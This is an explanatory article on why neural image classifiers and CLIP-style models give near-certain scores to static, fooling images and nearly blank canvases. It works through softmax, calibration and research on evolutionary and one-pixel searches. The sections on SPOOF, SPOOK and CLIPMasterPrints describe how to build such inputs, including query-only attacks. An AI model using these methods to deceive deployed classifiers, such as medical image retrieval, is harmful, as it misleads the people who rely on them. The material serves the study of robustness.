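# Why classifiers assign high confidence to synthetic off-manifold inputs, and what this means for safety-critical use

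## Classifier confidence and inputs unlike the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns. Engineers often use it to decide whether a system should act on a label or pass the image to a person.

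A classifier can assign very high confidence to an image that shows nothing. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a picture that looks to people like television static, but that a well-known network labelled a lion with near certainty. The network had been trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. A search program had altered the static over many generations and kept whatever raised the score, so the high score was not a chance result. Still, the output had the same form as the output for a real lion, with 1,000 probabilities, one of them close to 1. The explanation starts with how a network produces these probabilities.

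### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. With three classes and logits (2, 0, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first class gets a probability of 0.787 and the others 0.107 each.

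The logits (1002, 1000, 1000) give exactly the same probabilities as (2, 0, 0), because adding 1,000 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that the exponential overflows ordinary 32-bit arithmetic once a logit passes about 88, so the standard frameworks subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. This subtraction turns both triples into (0, −2, −2).

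Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so giving static low scores for every class does not lower it. Logits of −998, −1000 and −1000 give the first class a confidence of 0.787, the same as logits of 2, 0 and 0. Multiplying (2, 0, 0) by five widens the gaps and raises that confidence to 0.9999 without changing the top class.

Training tends to widen those gaps. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Barron and colleagues write this loss as $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how far the correct logit is above all the others combined. At a margin of 5, the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is about 0.007. At a margin of 10, the loss is about 0.00005. It never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss on images the network already classifies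 correctly by making the logits larger.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the average size of the logits grew during training in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. It also grew for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data and fit none of the ten classes. In small networks trained on arithmetic problems, Barron and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalises large parameters, stopped the margin at around 18 under a common optimiser setting, while without it the margin kept climbing. Even a margin of 18 is large enough to affect the reported confidence. Standard 32-bit code rounds the probability to exactly 1 from a margin of about 16.6 onwards, so a reported confidence of 100% can be a product of rounding.

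Confidence near 1 is therefore common. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured confidence and the gap between the two highest logits for three trained classifiers on standard image datasets.

| Image collection | Classes | Median confidence | Gap, 10th percentile | Gap, median | Gap, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.99999 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.9996 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 |
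| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 |

A gap of 14.4 makes the top class about 1.8 million times as probable as the runner-up. On that CIFAR-10 network an input with 99% confidence would fall below the median, so "over 99%" is a less remarkable figure for a piece of static than it sounds. The spread matters too: on CIFAR-100, 13.4% of images had a gap below 1, close to a change of label. These networks do produce low confidence for some inputs. But cross-entropy adds up losses over training images only, and if static is not among them, no term in the sum penalises a large gap there. (The gaps can even grow with distance from the data, for reasons that need some geometry.)

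### The missing answer

Softmax probabilities sum to one over a fixed list of classes. If the list has 1,000 classes and an image belongs to none of them, the network still has to divide all of the probability among those 1,000. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score that indicates which known class fits best, but not whether any of them fits. A 99% score for "lion" means that "lion" fits much better than the other 999 classes, but the image may still be a terrible match for all 1,000.

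This arrangement depends on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar term "closed-set assumption" for the stronger assumption that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An input can satisfy the first assumption but not the second, such as a photograph of a lion in thick fog.

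The obvious fix is to add a class for "none of these". The probabilities then sum to one over $K+1$ classes, so a high probability for the extra class forces down those of the known classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that a low probability for the extra class does not make any particular known class likely. The extra class is also meant to cover everything outside the known classes, but the network learns it only from the examples the developers collected. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of this, using images that had fooled an earlier network as the extra class, and got mixed results.

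Confidence, the largest of the $K$ class probabilities, also cannot be lower than $1/K$, because the probabilities sum to one. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.1%, which is low enough to indicate that the classifier is very uncertain. With two classes, such as benign and malignant, confidence is at least 50% whatever the image shows.

### Calibration

People who want to trust a confidence score usually ask whether it is calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, give the plain version: predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Formally, for every value $p$, the probability of a correct answer given confidence $p$ should equal $p$. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ test predictions into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin $S_b$, and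 average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but each term in the error is an average over a particular set of inputs. Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on every photograph, but when given static, one spreads its probability evenly over the classes and the other predicts "lion" with high confidence. Both have the same calibration error on a test set of photographs. Even a perfect score on that test set gives no information about how a classifier responds to static, because the set contains none.

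Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to set a rule for accepting or withholding predictions, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5% among those accepted. The best rule accepted predictions for about 85% of the test images, and 2% of the accepted predictions were wrong. The study was small, with one network from one training run, but the guarantee rests on standard mathematics. It also carries the standard condition that future images must come from the same population as the 1,000.

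In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. The networks were well calibrated on clean images, with an average calibration error between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15% and the calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly all of it due to overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data, did not prevent this when the researchers fitted it on clean images.

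Not all networks are overconfident, and not every shift makes calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that several newer ImageNet models are underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. As the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, the calibration error of these newer models fell, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and the models had started out underconfident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error on clean images to 0.016, but under the two heaviest levels of corruption it left EVA, another of the newer models, worse calibrated than no correction did. Whether corruption improves or worsens calibration therefore depends on the model. These images all still had a correct label among the available classes, whereas static has none, so the observed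 rate of correct answers on static is zero and any confidence above zero is too high.

Calibration error can also be very low on images that people cannot recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered correctly classified pictures until they looked like coloured noise, using a search that kept the network's predicted label unchanged. Confidence stayed near 1. Borji counted the original label as correct, so accuracy was 100% and the calibration error was close to 0. The calculation is correct, but it relies on a label that a human viewer could no longer infer from the picture.

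### What "far from the data" means

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Choosing these values at random almost always produces static. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space because they have regularities that random values lack. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Researchers often picture this part as a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, and call an input off-manifold if it lies far from anything the process behind the data would produce.

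The manifold picture is a useful idealisation, but nobody has written down the manifold of photographs or can measure an image's distance to it. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) treat the manifold as a hypothesis. They explain that direct measurements fail because distance in pixel values is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and because models of the probability of whole images are hard to build in so many dimensions. Salehi and colleagues report that some of the models researchers have built gave higher probability to abnormal images than to normal ones.

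Two pictures can be the same pixel distance from an original yet keep very different amounts of its recognisable content. For each altered picture found by the search in Borji's experiments, Borji made a companion by adding random noise to the same original, scaled to the same pixel distance. A second network, which had played no part in the search, still recognised about 49% of the altered pictures but only about 15% of the noisy ones. Measuring distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels replaces this problem with another, because the result then depends on the network.

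Experiments therefore use stand-ins for inputs far from the data: noise, patterns found by a search, or images from another collection. Each tests something slightly different. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gives some pictures of clothing very low uncertainty and some genuine digits high uncertainty. This result may not carry over to noise, and there is no agreed scale of distance from the data that would settle whether it does.

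### Four kinds of input

The literature on confident mistakes covers inputs of quite different origin, and results for one do not transfer automatically to another.

Random noise comes from a random number generator, without reference to any classifier. For example, one of Nguyen and colleagues' searches starts with images whose pixel values are all drawn uniformly at random. Researchers can use such noise to estimate averages, such as a network's typical confidence on static.

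A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise, constructed to get a high score for a chosen class. The lion made of static looks like random noise, but it is a fooling image because a search selected it. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) obtained such images by changing only a few per cent of the pixels in a black canvas. A successful search proves that these high-confidence inputs exist, but not how often they would occur without a search.

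An adversarial example is a real input changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label while people still see the original object. In the standard illustration, which Nguyen and colleagues take from earlier work, a network labels a photograph of a lion as a library after a change too small to notice. Unlike the static, the photograph has a correct label. Smith and Gal work from the hypothesis that adversarial examples also lie off the manifold, in regions where the training data do not constrain the network's output, and they offer some experimental evidence.

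Natural out-of-distribution inputs are real inputs that come from outside the training distribution and were not designed to fool a classifier. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bird that a classifier labels a nighthawk, although the bird's actual species is not on the classifier's list. In their tests on aircraft photographs, with half of the aircraft types left off the list, a stronger set of image features raised accuracy on the known types from 10% to 50%. But it also raised the share of confidently labelled unknown aircraft that a simple confidence rule let through, from 48% to 87%. The 48% and 87% figures depend on the rule's threshold, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

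## Experiments that construct inputs to win a high score

Random noise is the simplest of these inputs to produce, and some classifiers label it confidently even without a search for high-scoring samples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 noise samples to classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Ideally a classifier would spread its probability over the ten digits, so they counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. One deep network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 made it on 93.4% of 1,000 samples, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

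The problem does not require a deep network. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made the error on 59.8% of the MNIST noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the deep network's softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, the error rate fell to 68%. Those outputs do not have to sum to one, so the network could have given every digit a low value. The forced choice among known classes therefore explains only some of the errors. A radial basis function network, which gives a class a high probability only near a learned point, made no errors. But these networks generalise poorly, and the one tested averaged only 60.6% confidence on real digits.

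A camera could not produce these samples, because the researchers drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whereas MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1. About half of the values in a sample are therefore negative, and another 16% are above 1. The samples are also larger than MNIST digits when measured as vectors of 784 numbers. A typical sample has a length of about 28, the same as an entirely white image, while the digits are mostly black. Linear models give more extreme outputs for larger inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so some of the 98% may come from the scale of the noise. The figure is not a rate for static with valid pixel values.

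The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues then chose a target class and took one small step from a noise sample in the direction that most increased the probability of that class. A step succeeded if the network then gave the class at least 50% confidence. The success rate averaged 75.3% over the ten classes. It was lowest for "aeroplane", at 24.7%, and reached 100% for "truck", although no unaltered sample had been labelled a truck. They also trained a network that made no errors on plain noise, but a single step still caused errors.

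### Evolving an image for every class

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images for every class at once. Their program keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive, changes it at random and passes the result to the network. The new image replaces the archived image for any class where it gets a higher probability. The program needs only the network's output probabilities. An image that began as a candidate for one class can replace the archived image for another, and within a single run the winning images for three kinds of lizard looked much alike. Separate runs found different patterns for the same lizards, so the network was vulnerable to more than one pattern per class.

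The researchers encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding stores a separate number for every pixel value, starts from uniform random noise and at first changes each number with a probability of 10%. The resulting images look like static. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A CPPN is built from simple functions that easily produce regular patterns. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate gives left-right symmetry, and a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate gives repeated bands. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures of recognisable objects by choosing the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would also produce recognisable objects.

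On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took under 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The patterned images needed only a few generations, and some had patterns visibly related to their labels. Images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

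High confidence was harder to reach with static on ImageNet. The network was AlexNet, which mislabels 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. After 20,000 generations, the static images' median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. The typical winning pattern thus scored about as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph. This comparison slightly favours the patterns, because each was the best of many attempts, while the photographs were not chosen for high confidence.

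Dogs and cats were the main exception, with low scores even for patterned images. ImageNet has many classes for individual breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because its training data contained so many of them. Or it may have been hard to find a pattern that scores high for one kind of spaniel but not for another, and softmax gives each class lower confidence when several score high. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. If it is the second, the low confidence reflects competition between similar classes, and the network may still have scored the pattern as strongly dog-like.

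A third method, gradient ascent, uses the network's internals to compute how each pixel should change to raise the probability of a chosen class, changes the whole image slightly in that direction and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. When they added a penalty that kept pixel values small, the images became somewhat easier to recognise and average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%. Stronger blurring kept confidence below 99% for many classes. High scores were therefore easiest to reach without constraints that made the images look more natural.

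Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, later ran gradient ascent from noise while keeping every pixel within the valid range. They tested publicly released MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including some trained to resist adversarial examples. After 100 steps, every network gave 100% confidence for each target class. Networks can therefore make confident errors on unrecognisable images without impossible pixel values, although such values may have contributed to the errors in the earlier noise tests.

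### Repeated parts and shared weaknesses

Many of the patterned images repeat one element, such as the buttons in an image that AlexNet labelled a remote control. This might be a by-product of the encoding, which tends to produce repetition whether or not this raises the classifier's confidence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and measured the confidence again. It fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies in those images had been raising it.

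They infer that the network responds to small and medium-sized features more than to the overall structure of an object. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, and a classifier sensitive to the whole object should have lowered its score for an endless grid of them. The inference is reasonable but rests on modest evidence, since the drops were small and the researchers chose by hand what to remove. (Whether people can find the same features in such images is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

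Transfer tests measure how often images that fool one network also fool another. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against one network and tested them on a second with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both networks had at least 99% confidence in only 6.1% of them. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. When the labels agreed, the original network was nearly always more confident.

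Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, agreement on the label fell to between 17% and 21%, still far above the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 labels at random. A good part of what the search exploits is therefore common to networks trained on the same photographs, but the final rise to near-certainty is mostly specific to the network under attack. Combining three networks as a defence did not stop the search.

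### Repeating the searches on newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, so the results might have reflected a weakness of early networks. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated both evolutionary searches in December 2025 on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and combines information from all of them. On AlexNet, with the original settings, the median confidence was 90.81% for patterned images and 25.89% for static, close to the 2014 figures.

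The same researchers then tried SPOOF, a much simpler search with no population of images and no pattern generator. It starts with a black image and a target class, then repeatedly picks one pixel and one colour channel at random and gives that channel a random value. It keeps the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table below gives the results of all three searches, each with 50,000 queries per class, where one query is one image passed through the network.

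| Network | Search | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Patterned | 99.15% | 91.43% | 98.72% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Static | 99.91% | 93.76% | 99.14% | 100% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | Patterned | 81.82% | 72.77% | 97.12% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Static | 79.51% | 71.52% | 96.44% | 100% |
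| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterned | 92.41% | 87.23% | 99.68% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Static | 99.49% | 99.13% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The success rate is the share of the 1,000 classes for which the search succeeded. A search can succeed without reaching high confidence. Under the original settings, static had a success rate of 65.4% on AlexNet but a median confidence of about 26%. SPOOF had a median confidence of 96.85% on AlexNet but a mean of 75.42%, which suggests that a sizeable minority of classes had low scores.

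With about six times as many queries per class and a larger population, the median confidence for static on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. Nguyen and colleagues failed to reach high confidence with static for most classes in 2014 because their search was limited, not because AlexNet was particularly resistant to it. Any failed search may likewise reflect the limits of the method rather than resistance in the classifier. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier method that altered a few pixels of a blank image and worked on small datasets but failed on ImageNet. SPOOF later succeeded on ImageNet with a cruder rule for choosing changes, although it altered more pixels.

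The vision transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static and with SPOOF, while AlexNet was easier to fool with patterned images. Under the original settings for static, about 8,000 queries per class, the transformer's median confidence was already 95.08%, against 25.89% for AlexNet and 28.67% for ResNet-50. Part of this difference could come from the scale of the logits, since a network with larger gaps between its logits reaches 95% sooner. But the success rates for static give the same ranking, with 100% for the transformer, 81.34% for ResNet-50 and 65.4% for AlexNet, and rescaling the logits would not change which class comes top.

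This shows that larger datasets and better networks do not necessarily solve the problem seen in the early results, where static fooled small digit classifiers. ViT-B/16 is a much later design than AlexNet and performs well on ordinary photographs, yet it was the most vulnerable to images with no structure. Vision transformers are also the basis of many later systems. The experiment does not show that the transformer design is the cause, because it compares one trained copy of each network, and the three differ in size and training as well as design. ResNet-50 is also newer than AlexNet, but under the original settings its median for patterned images was much lower than AlexNet's (51.62% against 90.81%).

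SPOOF worked best when it started from a black image, slightly more slowly from a white one, and worst from random pixels, where ResNet-50 was very hard to fool but the transformer was still easy to fool. On MNIST, the search had to change 21% of the pixels to reach 99.68% confidence, far more than the few per cent needed on ImageNet, but in a 784-pixel MNIST image that is only about 165 pixels.

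Searches like these do not always reach high confidence. Galloway and colleagues ran gradient ascent on small three-layer networks trained with strong weight decay or very coarse numerical precision. Confidence stayed between about 29% and 78%, and the images began to look like real digits or objects. This is only a partial success. One of the networks classified just 56% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Weight decay also keeps logit gaps small on all inputs, so low confidence on noise does not by itself show that a network can tell noise from digits.

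### Starting from a real image

Two other recent projects began with a correctly classified photograph and removed its recognisable content. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) defines the search as a minimisation with a lower limit on the amount of change:

$$\min_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\| \ge \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the classification loss. The altered image $x'$ must stay at least a distance $\delta$ from the original. An ordinary adversarial example instead makes a small change that raises the loss. Borji, whose search turned photographs into coloured noise while confidence stayed near 1, uses the same formulation. In Borji's summary of the 2025 paper, which tested several ImageNet networks, 80% to 99% of the attacks succeeded against the network used to make the images, but fewer than 5% worked on another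 network.

Borji found that this transfer depends on the dataset. A second network kept the original label for about 97% of the altered MNIST digits, 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the images from ten ImageNet classes. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. Both ImageNet rates are below the 17% to 21% agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet on evolved patterns. The comparison is loose because the networks and methods differ, but it suggests that, at least on ImageNet, images with bars, buttons or stitching exploit features that many networks learn. Noise shaped by one network's gradients seems to exploit mostly that network.

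### Similarity scores in place of class probabilities

Many newer vision systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, converts an image into one vector and a text into another. Its score for the pair is their cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the text and the image are unrelated. In practice, even a good caption scores only about 0.3. A similarity of 0.33 should therefore be compared with the scores of real images, not read as 33% confidence.

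*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for single images that match many captions at once. The search raises an image's lowest similarity to any caption in a set, so matching only a few captions well is not enough. One resulting image scored about 0.54 against the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. For 25 ImageNet classes, a single image made with gradients outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. An image made using only CLIP's scores, without its internals, outscored 97.92%.

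The same images also scored highly on captions that were not used in the search, outscoring between 74% and 89% of the real photographs on average across the other 975 ImageNet classes. BLIP and SigLIP, newer models of the same kind, had the same weakness, while a CLIP version with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable. The method also worked when it started from a photograph and could change each pixel value by up to 15 steps out of 255, which left the photograph looking fairly natural. It gave poor results with a limit of 10 steps or fewer.

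Freiberger and colleagues connect the weakness to the modality gap. CLIP's image and text vectors point in somewhat different directions, so real images never come close to a perfect score, which leaves room for an artificial image to score higher. To test this, they closed part of the gap by shifting the two groups of vectors towards each other. This helped a good deal, mostly against images made before the change, which then outscored only 1% to 3% of real photographs. New images made against the altered model outscored 39% to 63%. A separate classifier trained to spot one type of these images was right 99.01% of the time.

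Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-pixel method to such models in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*. Their search, SPOOK, usually starts from a white canvas, tries 50,000 random changes and keeps those that raise the similarity to a chosen target. It never revisits a value it has already changed. The targets were captions for CLIP and radiology texts for BiomedCLIP, a medical model. For DINOv3, which learns from images without text, they were averages of real image vectors. In the table, "ranked first" is the share of constructed images that matched their own target better than any other target in the set. The sets had 1,000 targets for CLIP and DINOv3 and 500 for BiomedCLIP.

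| Model and target | Blank canvas | Real images | SPOOK images | Ranked first | Image changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet class captions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 94.1% | 0.29% |
| CLIP, Flickr30k photo captions | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 87.6% | 0.28% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet class averages | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 85.8% | 0.61% |
| BiomedCLIP, Open-i radiology reports | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 45.6% | 0.98% |
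| BiomedCLIP, ROCOv2 figure captions | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 51.4% | 0.84% |

The similarities are means. On DINOv3, the real images had the higher mean, but the SPOOK images had the higher median (0.64 against 0.61). DINOv3 has no text vectors, so it has no modality gap between text and images to exploit, yet nearly blank images still matched their targets about as well as photographs did. The problem can therefore arise without a modality gap, though a gap may make it worse in CLIP.

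For 91.2% of 500 chest X-rays from the Open-i collection, the medical model scored a nearly black canvas with no recognisable anatomy as a better match for the radiologist's report than the X-ray itself. On the second medical collection, this happened for 55.2% of pairs. A high score did not always mean a specific match, since fewer than half of the Open-i canvases scored highest with their own report. The researchers also chose this model and starting canvas after comparing several, so other medical models may be less vulnerable.

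These images can outrank real ones in a search engine. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues added 1,000 SPOOK images, one per class, to a gallery of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For 32.1% of class captions, the SPOOK image made for that class ranked first. In one medical example, BiomedCLIP ranked a nearly blank canvas above 500 real X-rays, and the canvas was the only evidence given to a separate language model. The language model's output correctly stated that the canvas had no diagnostic content, but the model had no X-ray to check.

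### Controls and fragility

The effect comes entirely from the choice of coloured dots on the white background. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues tested this with control images that had the same number of changes, but in random places and with random values. The target ranked first for only 0.1% of these images, which is the chance rate for 1,000 targets. On CLIP, their average similarity to the class captions was 0.14, lower than that of an untouched white canvas. For the ImageNet captions, the search kept about 440 of its 50,000 proposals.

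The researchers used an interpolation test to check whether a SPOOK image is a faint version of a real one. They gradually blended each SPOOK image into a matching photograph and measured the similarity at 100 points during the blend. If the dots carried a weak form of the photograph's content, adding the photograph should have strengthened the match. Instead, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the end. They conclude that the two images reach the target in different ways, and that SPOOK images lie in isolated pockets away from natural images.

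The first conclusion is well supported, but the test does not establish the second. A straight blend of two pictures is an unnatural image, like a double exposure, and blending follows only one of countless paths between them. The similarity could stay high along another path even though it dips along this one.

The images are also fragile. The share for which CLIP ranked the intended ImageNet caption first fell from 93.8% to 14.1% after ordinary JPEG compression, and to 4.7% after cropping to the central 90%. A system that compresses or crops its inputs would therefore stop most of these images. The tests do not cover a search that compresses every candidate before scoring it, which might find sturdier images. When images made for one version of CLIP were shown to a version with a different patch size, it ranked the target first for only about 1% of them, or fewer. The search failed almost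 completely when it started from random noise, even though SPOOF had fooled a vision transformer from such a start.

### How often such inputs arise without a search

Anyone who can read a model's scores can find high-scoring inputs with little computing time. SPOOF reached a median confidence of 95% on the vision transformer after 13,700 queries per class. Its full run of 50,000 queries took about six seconds per class on one modern graphics processor that handled many classes at once. This is relevant to systems where an attacker can submit images repeatedly.

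However, the percentages measure how often the search succeeds, which is easy to mistake for how often the classifier fails. A success rate of 100% on the vision transformer means that the search found an image for each of the 1,000 classes. Such images could be common among random pictures, or so rare that nobody would ever meet one by accident. Query counts cannot distinguish these cases, because each accepted change builds on the previous ones, so a search can reach an image in a few thousand steps that random sampling would almost never produce.

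The random-edit control comes closer to measuring a frequency, but only for one chosen target at a time. A speckled canvas that fails to match "Irish water spaniel" may still match another caption well. In Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network confidently labelled most of the noise but never as a truck, so the rate for one label can be far lower than the rate for all labels together. The first rate matters to an attacker who needs a particular label, while a system that acts on any label above a threshold is exposed to the second. Researchers can estimate the rate for all labels only by sampling inputs without selecting them for their scores.

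## Tests of what evidence such inputs contain

A search can raise a classifier's score for "baseball" by adding red stitching, which real baseballs have, or by arranging pixels in a pattern that happens to work only on that network's weights. The stitching is partial evidence that a person or another network could also use, but the pattern has no such connection to baseballs. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by removing or rearranging parts of real inputs and by showing constructed images to people.

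### Deleting most of a photograph

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. Their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's average value, until few pixels remain. The remaining pixels keep their original colours, so only the choice of which pixels to keep is artificial.

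On CIFAR-10, networks with three different architectures stayed at least 99% confident when given less than 5% of an image's pixels on average, or about 50 out of 1,024. Four people who tried to label 100 of these reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people labeling the full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier's strong evidence for a class comes from regions with no features that mean anything to people.

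The remnants could still contain a real signal that people overlook. This was checked by training new networks on the remnants alone and testing them on remnants of the test images. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Design | Original network, full images | Original network, selected 5% of pixels | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
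| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels contain valid statistical patterns of the dataset, which networks can use to reach high test accuracy. If so, the fault would lie with the data as much as with the networks. But the pixels were selected, in the test images as well, to support the class that a trained network had predicted. The selection can therefore reveal that network's prediction, and another network could reach high test accuracy by inferring the prediction from which pixels were kept.

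Randomly chosen pixels cannot leak the answer in this way, yet networks trained on them reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate expected from guessing. So a random 5% of a photograph's pixels contains real evidence about its class. A well-chosen 5% probably contains more, but the experiment cannot separate that evidence from the leak.

A transfer test suggests that much of the signal is specific to the network that chose the pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy. On the same remnants, a second ResNet18, trained on the same full photographs from different starting weights, reached 25.8%, and networks of the other two designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. These three figures are still above the 10% expected from guessing.

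On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels were near the image's borders. In a pizza image they traced the plate and the table, and in a giant panda image they included bamboo. Bamboo is real evidence in this dataset because photos of pandas often include it, but it is evidence about the setting and would be there without the panda.

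### How the search shapes the answer

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran a similar test on 15 ImageNet classifiers, some with over a billion parameters. They looked for the smallest set of pixels for which a network still ranks the original label first, regardless of its confidence. The largest recent networks, which are also more accurate than the older ones, needed the fewest pixels. The lowest figures for ConvNeXt and EVA models were about 5% of the image, compared with 10% to 16% for ordinary vision transformers and 23% to 25% for the older Inception family.

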